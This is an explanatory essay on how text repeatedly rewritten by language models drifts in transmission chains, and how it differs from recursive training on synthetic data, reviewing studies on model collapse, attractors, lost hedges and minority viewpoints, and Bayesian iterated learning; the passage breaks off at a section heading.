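# In-context transmission chains and recursive training on model-generated text

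## Two ways in which models' text feeds back into models

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment should come next. This text can return to language models in two ways. First, people ask a model to summarise, translate or polish it, and may then do the same with the result. Second, developers train new models on it, sometimes because it was in the web data they collected and sometimes because they had a model write it for training.

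Researchers simulate the repeated rewriting with a transmission chain, a laboratory version of the game of telephone, and the repeated training with recursive training, in which each model learns from text that an earlier one produced. Rare or qualified content can disappear in both, but a result about one may not hold for the other, because a transmission chain changes only the text, while recursive training also changes the model.

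### Weights, prompts and training

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training determines and that stay fixed while people use the model. Given a user's input, called the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Sampling means picking at random according to those probabilities, so one prompt can produce many different answers. Raising a setting called the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

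General training, or pretraining, starts with weights that encode nothing useful. The program predicts the next token of an existing text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over a huge corpus produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been tuned as an assistant. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

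Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences, which adjusts the weights to favour answers that people or other models rated higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts methods that let a finished model use more computing power on an answer as post-training.

Through in-context learning, a prompt can change a model's answers without changing its weights. If someone pastes an essay against promise-breaking into the prompt, the model may answer questions about promises more sternly, but only while the essay stays in the prompt. If a developer instead fine-tunes the model on a thousand such essays, the weights change, and any sternness the model acquires will carry over to every later conversation, even without an essay in the prompt.

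### The two processes

A transmission chain has a short formal statement. Write M for the model and read the sign ~ as "is a random draw from":

text(t+1) ~ M( · | instruction, text(t) )

Each step is one generation. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) specify that the model, the wording of the instruction and the decoding settings must stay the same at every step. Only the current text carries over from earlier steps, so the sequence is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one.

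In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) used the same scheme for 50 generations. They started from human-written texts and told the model to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 steps. Each step was a new call to the model with no record of earlier calls, so only the text carried information from one step to the next.

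Recursive training needs two lines, because a second thing moves:

D(t) ~ M(t)

M(t+1) = Train( W, D(t) )

Here D(t) is a dataset, usually thousands of texts, that the model of generation t has written. Training on D(t) starts from weights W and produces the model of generation t+1, which writes the next dataset, D(t+1). Training data written by a model is called synthetic data.

The second line is a simplification, since the training set may hold more than the latest synthetic text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, give a fuller version. They let the next dataset come from a mixture:

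p(next) = α·p(new model) + β·p(previous data) + γ·p(original data)

The three shares add up to one. For the mathematical results in the body of their paper, they set β and γ to zero, so all the training data comes from the newest model. In their experiments with a small language model, OPT-125m, one run used no original data after the first generation, and another kept a random 10% of it.

The two processes also differ in that a chain handles one text at a time, while training handles a population of texts. If a sentence drops out of a chain at step 3, the model at step 4 cannot copy it. The effect of training depends on how often something occurs across the texts, so if a sentence drops out of half the passages that contain it, the next model still trains on the other half.

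The literature does not always distinguish between the two processes. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a study of repeated translation and rephrasing, states that iterative generation can trigger model collapse, a term that usually refers to the loss of diversity or accuracy over generations of recursive training. By contrast, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), who ran chains of predictions with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, distinguish "in-context" from "in-weight" learning and argue that their procedure avoids model collapse because it involves no training.

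Zhu and Griffiths are right under the definitions used here. A chain may end in very impoverished text, but the same model will treat a new human text exactly as it would have before the chain began. The broken-telephone study is about a loss of diversity in the text that circulates, which can be real and serious even if every model involved stays the same.

### Three designs

In the formula for recursive training, the starting weights W can come from the same base model in every generation or from the previous generation's model, which is then trained further. Together with the in-context transmission chain, these two options make three designs.

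| Design | What passes to the next generation | What resets |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model (a transmission chain) | The latest text | The prompt: earlier texts are gone. The weights never move |
| Fresh retraining | Text from the latest model | The weights, which go back to the base model |
| Continued training | Text from the latest model, and its weights | Nothing inside the model |

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, used fresh retraining. In each of ten generations, they had the latest model write 50,000 passages, then fine-tuned the original base model on them rather than continuing to train the previous fine-tuned model. They explain that whatever accumulates over the generations must have passed through the data, because each generation starts from the same weights. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*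 (2026) also returns to an identical base model each time.

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) drew each generation's base model at random from four small models by different developers. Shumailov and colleagues also describe each training cycle as starting from a pre-trained model, but for later generations they used the model that had done best on the original human text as the base.

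*Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) is a recent example of continued training. Each generation starts from the previous generation's adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the rest of the model stays frozen. The paper writes the sequence as D0 → M0 → D1 → M1 and so on, but fresh retraining would be written the same way. The arrows show only where the data come from, so readers have to check the text for the starting weights.

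Continued training complicates comparisons between generations, because a fourth-generation model has had more training than a first-generation one. The biomedical study controls for this with a condition in which the model is trained just as often, but always on the original human-authored data.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compared both kinds of training in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on about 28,000 human-written professional biographies, then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. Their measures included a gap score for how unequally the model recognised professions in men's and women's biographies, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

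When the model wrote by continuing the opening words of human biographies, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 under continued training and to 17.9 under fresh retraining. The MMLU score fell from 42 to 32 under continued training, but only to 39 under fresh retraining. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fresh retraining reduces the damage.

The other way of generating text, in which the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, complicates that result. The gap under continued training rose and then fell back to 13.5, while under fresh retraining it climbed to 18.9. But by then continued training had lowered the MMLU score to 25, about what guessing would score on a four-option test, and had made the model worse at recognising professions overall, so the smaller gap doesn't mean the model was better. The more consistent finding is that continued training erodes general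 knowledge faster. Which design amplifies a bias more seems to depend on how the text was produced. These results also come from a single experiment on one very small model.

Studies described as "recursive training" can differ in what they do with old data as well as in which model they train. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point out that many prominent studies delete all earlier data after each round and train only on the newest output, which they consider unrealistic. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) sorts earlier work by whether models train on synthetic text alone, with continued access to real data, or on a contaminated mixture. Any of these ways of handling data can be combined with either kind of training. Kovač and colleagues combined fresh retraining with a growing pool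 that also received new human posts, whereas Proskurina and colleagues, in their continued-training runs, discarded the old synthetic biographies each time.

Human text can also enter recursive training through the prompts. Shumailov and colleagues had every generation continue blocks of the original human text, and in the biomedical study every generation answered the original questions. Training data that look wholly synthetic may therefore still be shaped by human text in every round, whereas a transmission chain receives its starting text only once.

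Many AI systems use retrieval, which means they look up documents and place them in the prompt before answering. *RAG Collapse* (2026) considers systems that retrieve their own earlier output. As in a chain, the weights don't change, but these systems can retrieve text from any earlier time, so the process has a longer memory than a chain does.

### One passage through each design

Take a short moral passage, invented for the purpose:

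Breaking a promise is usually wrong, though it may be justified when keeping it would seriously harm someone. A minority of philosophers hold that a promise binds even then.

It has a rule, an exception, some hedging ("usually", "may") and a minority position.

**Unchanged model.** The model receives the passage with Ghafouri and Ferrara's instruction, "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." It might write, "Breaking a promise is wrong unless keeping it would cause serious harm." The next call receives only that sentence. The minority position can come back only if the model supplies it from its weights, which it isn't instructed to do.

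Ghafouri and Ferrara's results make this outcome plausible. In their chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash, hedges in a news story had a half-life of one step, and a balanced text with three perspectives on data privacy kept an average of 0.91 of them after 100 steps. This evidence is limited, though, because the half-life is based on two hedges in one article about library renovations, and the perspectives were counted using keywords. The model was also told to pass on "the important parts", which encourages cutting, and neither text was about right and wrong.

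**Fresh retraining.** In this case the passage must be part of a larger training set. Suppose it is one of 10,000 short passages on promises, of which 2,000 mention the minority position. Fine-tuning the base model on all of them shifts its weights towards writing similar passages, and this one passage contributes a tiny share of the shift. The experimenter then asks the tuned model for 10,000 new passages, of which, suppose, 1,500 mention the minority position. The experimenter carries only these new passages, not the tuned model, into the next round.

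Each generation is trained afresh from the base model, whose general training probably included plenty of human writing on promises, including strict views, so none of that background is lost between generations. The decline from 2,000 to 1,500 is only in the dataset, and restoring the original passages would undo it.

**Continued training.** The first round is the same, down to the 1,500. But the next round starts from the tuned model, which is already slightly biased against the minority position, and pushes it further with data that have the same bias. Swapping in the original passages would no longer restore the earlier state immediately, because training would first have to reverse the bias. Proskurina and colleagues make the same point about their discarded biographies, whose influence persists in the model's parameters.

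### From the chain to the trained model

If an experimenter runs the promise passage through a chain and the hedges and the minority position disappear within a few steps, what can we conclude about a model that later trains on such passages?

Developers already train models on AI-shaped moral text, meaning text about right and wrong that a model wrote, rewrote or summarised. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution", a long document on the values and conduct it wants from them. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude uses this document to write synthetic data, including conversations and rankings of possible answers, on which the company can train future versions of Claude. Anthropic has also trained models on model-written documents about the constitution and on model-written stories of AIs behaving admirably.

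This is a step of recursive training with moral content. In a bare chain, the model writes each text from only the previous one. Here the constitution can stay in the prompt, so the model can draw on the same source for every new text, and that difference may matter a great deal.

A chain measures what one model tends to write when given a certain text. To draw conclusions about a trained model, the experimenter has to make two more assumptions, either of which can fail while the other holds. The first is that the text in the training corpus has changed in roughly the way the chain's text did, although it came from other prompts and has probably been filtered and mixed with human writing. The second is that training on passages that leave out the minority position makes a model less likely to bring it up, even though that position appeared many times in the base model's general training data.

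## What happens to text passed repeatedly through an unchanged model

Psychologists ran transmission chains on people long before language models existed. Each person retold the previous person's version of a story. *From Storytelling to Facebook*, a study of human retelling, reports that three people per chain is standard and enough to show which kinds of detail people prefer to pass on.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had the January 2023 version of ChatGPT summarise stories from five earlier human experiments, then summarise its own summaries, for three steps. Like the people in those experiments, ChatGPT favoured details that fit gender stereotypes over those that didn't, bad news over good, gossip over the weather, and warnings about a product over neutral facts about it. One story included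 ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to steal it. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these details negatively.

Most of the change came at the first step, and the later summaries were fairly stable. Acerbi and Stubbersfield concluded that a single summary would have been enough to expose the biases. But they told ChatGPT to shorten the story each time, so the experiment mainly measured what it dropped first. Testing whether very different texts become similar would require longer chains and instructions that don't force the text to shrink.

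### Fifty steps with six models

Perez and colleagues ran such chains on 20 human texts (scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments). Each chain ran for 50 steps under one of three instructions. From strictest to loosest, these were to rephrase the text "without modifying its meaning", to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. With five repetitions per text, each pairing of model and instruction had 100 chains.

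The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. All are now old, so the exact values their texts settled on are a poor guide to current systems. The effect of the instructions is more likely to hold for newer models.

Software scored each text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. For toxicity, a classifier estimated the probability that the text was rude or disrespectful. Positivity was scored from −1 to 1 using a list of emotionally charged words. Difficulty was calculated from sentence length and long words, and length was the number of characters.

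Toxicity fell very quickly to near zero. Positivity hardly changed when the models rephrased text, but changed more under the looser instructions. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

One of the starting texts was an angry comment from a Vietnam veteran to a former friend, who had accused him of lying and sneered at his service. GPT-3.5 was told to rephrase the comment while preserving its meaning, and after 50 rephrasings the text still ended the friendship and gave the reasons, but in measured prose. The grievance disappeared under the other two instructions. The chain ended in advice about forming authentic relationships when the model was told to take inspiration from the text, and in a tender farewell to someone who had died when it was told to continue the text.

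A single step can reveal a model's bias without showing how far repeated steps will take it. Perez and colleagues compared the scores after the first step with those after each later step, and in most conditions the difference grew steadily, especially under the looser instructions. For one starting text, Mistral-7B's output looked less toxic than the smaller Llama's after one step, but by the ninth generation the Llama's output was much less toxic.

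Perez and colleagues also compared the base and assistant versions of two models, Mixtral and the larger Llama. Texts from the assistant versions settled at shorter lengths and higher difficulty. Toxicity and positivity settled at about the same level in both versions, although post-training strengthened the pull towards low toxicity. They suggest that careful selection of training data had already brought the base models close to human preferences. A simpler possibility is that most human writing isn't abusive, so even a model that only imitates it will drift away from abuse.

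### Measuring an attractor

An attractor is a value towards which repeated rewriting moves texts that started in different places. To estimate one, Perez and colleagues plotted each text's score at the start against its score after 50 steps, and fitted a straight line:

end = I + s × start

Here I is the line's intercept and s its slope. Now suppose that another 50 steps would act on the text in the same way. The attractor is the score that a further 50 steps would leave unchanged, so it satisfies

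position = I + s × position

which gives

position = I / (1 − s)

Subtracting the position from both sides of the first equation shows how fast a text approaches it:

end − position = s × (start − position)

Every block of 50 steps multiplies the remaining distance by s, so it removes a fraction 1 − s of that distance. This fraction is the attractor's strength.

If I = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the position is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and the strength is 0.5. Texts that start at 0.2 and 1.0 then move as follows.

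| Steps | Text starting at 0.2 | Text starting at 1.0 | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

One text rises and the other falls, and the gap between them halves with each block of 50 steps. The strength is defined per block, so a strength of 0.5 means that half the distance closes over 50 steps, not in a single rewriting.

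By this measure, the instruction to continue produced stronger attractors than the instruction to rephrase, by 0.22 to 0.42. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, by 0.24 to 0.47.

The formula yields an attractor whenever the slope s lies between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues found one for every combination of model, instruction and property, but even a slope of 0.95, which means a very weak pull, would have counted. An attractor's strength is therefore more informative than its existence. To check the method, they fitted the line to only the first ten generations, and its predictions roughly matched the texts' measured properties after fifty.

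A straight line also describes only the average. With both Llama models, positivity scores split into two clusters, so an attractor's position can fall between them, at a value few texts have. A strength of 1 means that the starting score no longer predicts the average final score, but the final texts may still differ widely from one another.

Perez and colleagues treat an attractor as a fixed point of the process. They do not assume that it reveals the model's prior, the probabilities the model assigns to hypotheses before receiving any data.

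### What a hundred relays remove

Ghafouri and Ferrara asked which parts of a message survive. They ran 100 chains for each condition, always using Gemini 3.0 Flash and telling it to share "the important parts".

Their first text was a 195-word news article in which they had marked 26 items of information in advance. The final texts were about 50 words long and kept about nine of the items on average. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived and the city council's name survived half the time, but quotations and most percentages disappeared early. The order in which items were lost and the fact that the loss nearly stopped are more interesting than the shortening itself.

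**Certainty.** The article lost its hedges almost at once, but in the second study the texts converged on a moderate level of assertiveness. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same factual content but different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank by 87.5%, though the texts that started out assertive still ended slightly higher.

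If moral text behaves the same way, a chain would make "usually wrong" a little firmer and soften "always and absolutely wrong". The evidence is ten versions of one paragraph on a scientific topic, so this is only a reasonable guess.

**Balance between viewpoints.** In the third study, the text on data privacy that lost most of its three perspectives began as a description of people's views and tended to end as an analysis of "pillars" or "principles". Words that instruct the reader, such as "ensure" and "prioritize", rose from about 1.1 to 3.1 per 100 words. All the texts initially acknowledged that every approach involves trade-offs, but only 59% still did by the end.

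Ghafouri and Ferrara stress that the texts hardly began to advocate anything. The average score on a five-point advocacy scale rose only from 1.04 to 1.88. But the standard deviation rose from 0.20 to 1.46, which is very wide for an average so close to the bottom of the scale, so most texts must have stayed neutral while a minority became clearly prescriptive. That minority matters more than the average to someone worried about what a chain does to moral text.

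**Competing arguments.** The fourth study used two disputes, one over allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and one over a controversial speaker at a university. Each text contained a strong and a weak argument for each side. Following earlier research on public opinion, "strong" meant persuasive and quick to come to mind, and a weak argument could still be valid. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured an argument's survival by counting how many of its eight key ideas remained in the text.

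When the arguments were passed on together, the strong ones kept 25% of their key ideas and the weak ones 14%. Which side an argument supported made almost no difference. When each argument was passed on alone, most of the strong arguments' advantage disappeared. The weak argument that inviting the speaker would harm the university's reputation kept 38% of its ideas alone, but 15% when passed on with the others. The strong argument from free speech kept 18% alone and 27% with the others.

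The paper concludes that competition damages weak arguments most, but its test of that difference was inconclusive (p = .13) because it compared only eight arguments. Still, the conclusion fits the promise passage from the previous section, where the minority position competes for space in a short text with a rule and an exception that most readers would think of first.

For their last study, on morally charged emotion, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a social media post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. An AI judge named the main emotion in the text at intervals along the chain. After 100 steps, it still labeled 96% of the anxious posts as anxious, 94% of the angry ones as angry, 89% of the joyful ones as joyful and 32% of the hopeful ones as hopeful.

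Disgust, which the post expressed through moral condemnation and words about contamination, remained in only 4%. The judge classed 61% of those posts as hopeful and 33% as anxious.

The angry post also spoke of betrayal and a wish for retribution, and its anger survived, so chains don't seem to strip out moral condemnation in general. The judge had to choose one of the five emotions, with no option for "neutral", so it might well label a bland announcement of a new job and a new city as "hope". The forced choice can't be the whole explanation, because on a separate scale from 0 to 5 the hope in the disgusted posts rose from 1.4 to 3.0 while the disgust fell from 5.0 to 1.6. But with only one post for each emotion, the result might also depend on the wording of the disgusted one.

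Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that ChatGPT favoured bad news, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains made negative posts less negative. These results are compatible because a summary can keep the bad news and report it calmly. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which details survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara scored the tone of the whole text. The studies also used different models and instructions.

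### How people judged the final texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each of the five kinds of text. Some read an original and others read a version from the end of a chain. Readers of the original news article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, while readers of the final version answered 42% correctly. But the final versions of the sweetener texts seemed more credible to readers than the originals, whether the original was hedged or assertive. This is partly to be expected, since Ghafouri and Ferrara had written those originals to sound too timid or too confident.

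Readers rated the original text on the campus speaker 6.46 out of 7 for presenting both sides fairly, and the final version 4.46. Their support for hosting the speaker hardly differed between the two versions, but readers of the final version were less confident in their own position.

One question came close to a moral judgement. After reading the text on data privacy, participants rated how strongly they agreed that organisations which fail to balance the competing concerns are acting irresponsibly. Agreement was 5.92 among readers of the original and 5.42 among readers of the final version. The difference is small, but it suggests that a chain can weaken readers' moral reactions without adding arguments against them.

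Before any of these readers saw a text, the model rewrote it once more for "a human reader". The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the chain and this final rewriting. The final rewriting alone had a large effect on emotional text. The share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and the share of angry posts that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful.

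### How the set-up can create or hide drift

The anxiety in the text remained almost intact after a hundred relays between AI agents, but a new instruction removed most of it in one step. Whether a chain drifts may therefore depend as much on the instruction as on the model.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of experiments on groups of AI agents, gives an example of an instruction that hides drift. An earlier telephone-game study had found that 15 agents could pass on a rumour with high fidelity, but its prompt told them to do so "as accurately as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated the experiment without that phrase, and again with agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. It concluded that the fidelity came from the prompt rather than from the agents' natural behaviour.

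Perez and colleagues more directly tested the effect of how much freedom an instruction gives the model. They asked the smaller Llama to write a new text with "very minor", "a few small", "moderate", "notable" or "radical" changes. More freedom produced stronger attractors for every property except length. Rewording the three main instructions without changing what they asked for made little difference.

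The measured drift depends on the instruction given to the model, and no instruction is neutral. An instruction to be accurate measures how well the model can preserve a text, a loose instruction measures what it writes when it doesn't have to preserve the text, and an instruction to pass on the important parts measures what it treats as important. These results could differ greatly for moral text, and the right instruction depends on how people will use the model.

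Chain experiments also hold fixed some choices that vary in practice. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a study of messages relayed between agents, notes that earlier chain experiments never varied the message format. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, adding languages or models to a chain often increased the distortion. Perez and colleagues alternated two models in one chain and found that the chain's attractor often, but not always, lay between those of the two models.

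**Temperature.** Geng and colleagues had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. With greedy decoding, the chains soon fell into loops. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models sampled words at random, they kept producing new sentences for much longer. For GPT-4o-mini, the decoding method mattered more than which of two prompts the researchers used.

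A higher temperature therefore makes the wording more varied. Yet in the experiments by Perez and colleagues it also made attractors stronger, at least for the instructions to rephrase and to take inspiration. Both can happen because a chain can produce a new sentence at every step while its toxicity settles at one level. Counting distinct sentences would miss this convergence. Conversely, a chain stuck in a greedy loop may look stable only because it stopped at the first wording that leads back to itself.

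Perez and colleagues chose their starting texts to cover the full range of scores. An extreme score is partly an accident of wording, so even a faithful paraphrase will tend to score closer to the middle. The attraction estimated from the fitted line therefore includes this shift. To separate the shift from actual attraction, an experimenter could have people paraphrase the same starting texts once and measure how far the scores move.

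A score can also miss a change of meaning. The positivity tool looks up the emotional charge of words, so it would give a low score both to a passage that condemns cruelty and to one that recommends it, and a chain could turn one into the other without changing the score. Keyword counts can do the opposite and record a loss when the meaning survives. Ghafouri and Ferrara counted a perspective as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they would have missed a good paraphrase that used other words.

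Cleaning the data can hide drift too. In one chain where Mistral-7B continued a text about making a Chinese board game more accessible, the number of hashtags rose from 12 to 283 in a single step, and later texts contained little else. Perez and colleagues removed such hashtags before their main analysis and reported the episode separately. This sensibly kept a few chains from dominating the length results, but it also means that the attractors they report for that model and instruction don't reflect this failure.

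### The evidence closest to moral text

No published experiment seems to have run a transmission chain on moral arguments or dilemmas. The closest may be the fifth experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield, which used stories modelled on creation myths. The stories appear to come from a human study by Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, which included moral information among several kinds of content. ChatGPT, like people, was best at keeping negative, social and biologically strange details. If the stories are the same, moral details survived less well than these, though a moral detail in a myth is very different from an argument about what someone ought to do.

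In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to summarise moral and political texts whose values conflicted with majority opinion in the United States. GPT-3 summarised a section of Australian firearms law as a warning about lost liberty, and a speech by Angela Merkel in favour of admitting refugees as a case for limiting immigration. In almost every set of three to five attempts, at least one summary changed the values of the original, often towards views that surveys find are common in the United States. Summaries of some texts kept the original values, including those of a speech against sexual violence by Tarana Burke, the founder of the #MeToo movement.

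Every attempt began again from the original text, so this was not a chain. It shows that one summary could reverse a position, but not whether further summaries would have moved it further or settled down. The authors chose the passages to provoke such conflicts and judged the results themselves. GPT-3 also misread some of the material badly, so it is hard to tell a shift in values from a failure to understand. In a doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), the lead author reports having re-examined the raw data and rewritten the study. The revised version, published in March 2026, describes its evidence as "exploratory".

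*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) had three models discuss a moral dilemma over several rounds and then reflect on it privately. Groups gave more utilitarian answers than single models, meaning they were more willing to accept harm to one person for a greater total benefit. But the models in a group exchange reasons, whereas each model in a chain only receives one text, so this result doesn't imply that a chain of rewritings would make a text more utilitarian.

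*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested how models respond to a single opposing view. The models moved towards the view if it was fairly close to their own, but much less if it was beyond a certain distance. That distance tended to be greater for newer models. If rewriting follows a similar pattern, how a model treats a moral text might depend on how far the text is from the model's own view. The straight line that Perez and colleagues fitted couldn't represent such a threshold.

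The same study had GPT-4o reword a sample of the dilemmas in two ways and compared the models' most common answers. The answer was the same for the original and both rewordings in only 50 to 75% of the dilemmas. A model's verdict on a dilemma might therefore change after a chain because of the wording alone. The ranking of the dilemmas was much more stable, so changes across many dilemmas would be better evidence of drift than a change in one.

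The most recent evidence seems at first to show that values barely drift. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave about 1,200 simulated people a background and a set of values taken from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each character then took part in about six conversations on subjects such as unemployment benefits and water limits for farmers. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, the values of 1.9% of characters drifted with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model. The more lenient rule, which also accepted a "balanced" position as faithful, gave rates of 0.8% to 2.4%.

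These characters were much more constrained than a text in a chain because each prompt gave the model the character's profile and a summary of the character's earlier conversations, reminders that a chain doesn't provide.

The timing of the measurements matters even more. Atif and colleagues measured drift from each character's first two conversations, and by then more than half of the characters already failed to express their assigned values. Much of the change in the text chains also came early, so measuring from the tenth step of a chain would also show low drift.

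Most of the change in the characters' values took place before the researchers began to measure drift, so comparing the final values with the assigned ones gives a different result. At the start, 19.8% of characters held moderate positions on both of the survey's main scales. By the end, the share was 13.0% with GPT-4o and 6.6% with Gemma. Many characters had moved towards traditional values and a concern with economic and physical security. Gemini had moved the confidence of the sweetener texts towards the middle, but these two models left fewer characters there.

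## Whether a chain reveals the model's prior

Chains that start from very different texts can end with similar ones. One possible explanation is that at each step the model fills in whatever the previous text left open with its own prior expectations, until only those expectations remain. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a result of this kind for idealised learners. If the result also held for language models, a chain of moral texts would reveal the model's prior on moral questions, which would help predict the training text it would write for a later model.

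### The theorem

Griffiths and Kalish wanted to know how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In their model, a learner sees data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses that hypothesis to produce new data for the next learner. Each learner starts with a prior, p(h), and updates it by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) · p(h) / p(d)

The likelihood, p(d | h), is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and p(d) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The result, p(h | d), is the posterior.

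The theorem has three main conditions: all learners share one prior, the likelihood they use when learning matches how their predecessors produce data, and each learner samples its hypothesis from its posterior. Sampling means that a learner adopts a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.6 in 60% of cases. Under these conditions, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches its prior probability as the chain gets longer, wherever the chain began.

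An invented example has two hypotheses about promises. A promise may be broken under the lenient hypothesis if keeping it would cause serious harm, but under the strict one it must be kept even then. The prior is 0.7 for the lenient hypothesis and 0.3 for the strict one. Whoever holds a hypothesis makes statements that match it with probability 0.8.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 chains currently have a lenient learner and 300 have a strict one, and each learner passes on one statement. On average, the lenient learners make 560 lenient statements and 140 strict ones, while the strict learners make 60 lenient statements and 240 strict ones. So 620 new learners see a lenient statement. By Bayes' rule, each of them adopts the lenient hypothesis with probability 560/620, which gives 560 lenient learners. The other 380 see a strict statement and adopt the lenient hypothesis with probability 140/380, which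 gives another 140 and brings the total back to 700.

The same argument in symbols covers any number of hypotheses and any amount of data, with the sums running over all possible data:

Σ p(h | d) · p(d) = Σ p(d | h) · p(h) = p(h)

This shows that if one learner's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior, the next learner's is too. A standard result about Markov chains implies that other distributions move towards the prior, provided that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. If the first learner is strict, the next is lenient with probability 0.48, and the three after that with probabilities 0.63, 0.68 and 0.69. If statements always matched the learner's hypothesis, a chain could never leave its starting hypothesis, and the result would not apply.

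Griffiths and Kalish also explain the result through Gibbs sampling, a method for drawing from a complicated joint distribution by taking one variable at a time and drawing it given the current values of the others. In iterated learning, the two variables are the hypothesis and the data. Learning draws a hypothesis given the data, and speaking draws data given the hypothesis. Alternating between them is Gibbs sampling from p(d | h) · p(h), so in the long run the hypotheses follow p(h).

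The amount of data each learner passes on affects only how fast the chain approaches the prior. In the promise example, the chain ends at 0.7 whether learners pass on one statement or two, but each generation leaves 32% of the remaining distance to the prior with one statement and 51% with two.

Someone watching a chain of texts sees the data but not the hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish show that the distribution of the data also converges, to what a learner would produce after drawing a hypothesis from the prior. In the example, 62% of statements end up lenient (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The result also holds if learners average their predictions over all hypotheses instead of choosing one, so a language model wouldn't have to state a moral view for the theorem to apply to it.

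### Picking the likeliest hypothesis

Now suppose that each learner adopts whichever hypothesis has the higher posterior probability. The prior and the statements are as before.

| Statements passed on | Final share of lenient learners who sample | Final share of lenient learners who pick the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

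A learner that sees one statement always adopts the hypothesis it supports, because a strict statement favours the strict hypothesis by 4 to 1 and the prior favours the lenient one by only 7 to 3. The chain then switches from lenient to strict 20% of the time and switches back at the same rate, so it spends half its time on each hypothesis.

When a learner sees two statements that disagree, the prior determines its choice. A lenient learner therefore has a strict successor only if it makes two strict statements, which happens with probability 0.04. A strict learner has a lenient successor unless both of its statements are strict, so its probability of switching is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The final share of lenient learners is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.9. An odd number of statements can't tie, so the advantage disappears again at three.

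The end state also hardly depends on how strong the prior is. With two statements, any prior for the lenient hypothesis between just over 0.5 and about 0.94 leads to the same end state of 0.9. Griffiths and Kalish found the same in their two-language example. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) shows that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases in this way. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* suggests that the strength of a constraint in learners may be unrelated to how strongly it appears in the world's languages.

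If 90% of the learners at the end of a chain are lenient, they may have sampled with a prior of 0.9 or picked the most likely view with a prior of 0.51. To infer the prior from the end state, one has to know how the learners choose and how much they pass on.

### Reading GPT-4's prior from its predictions

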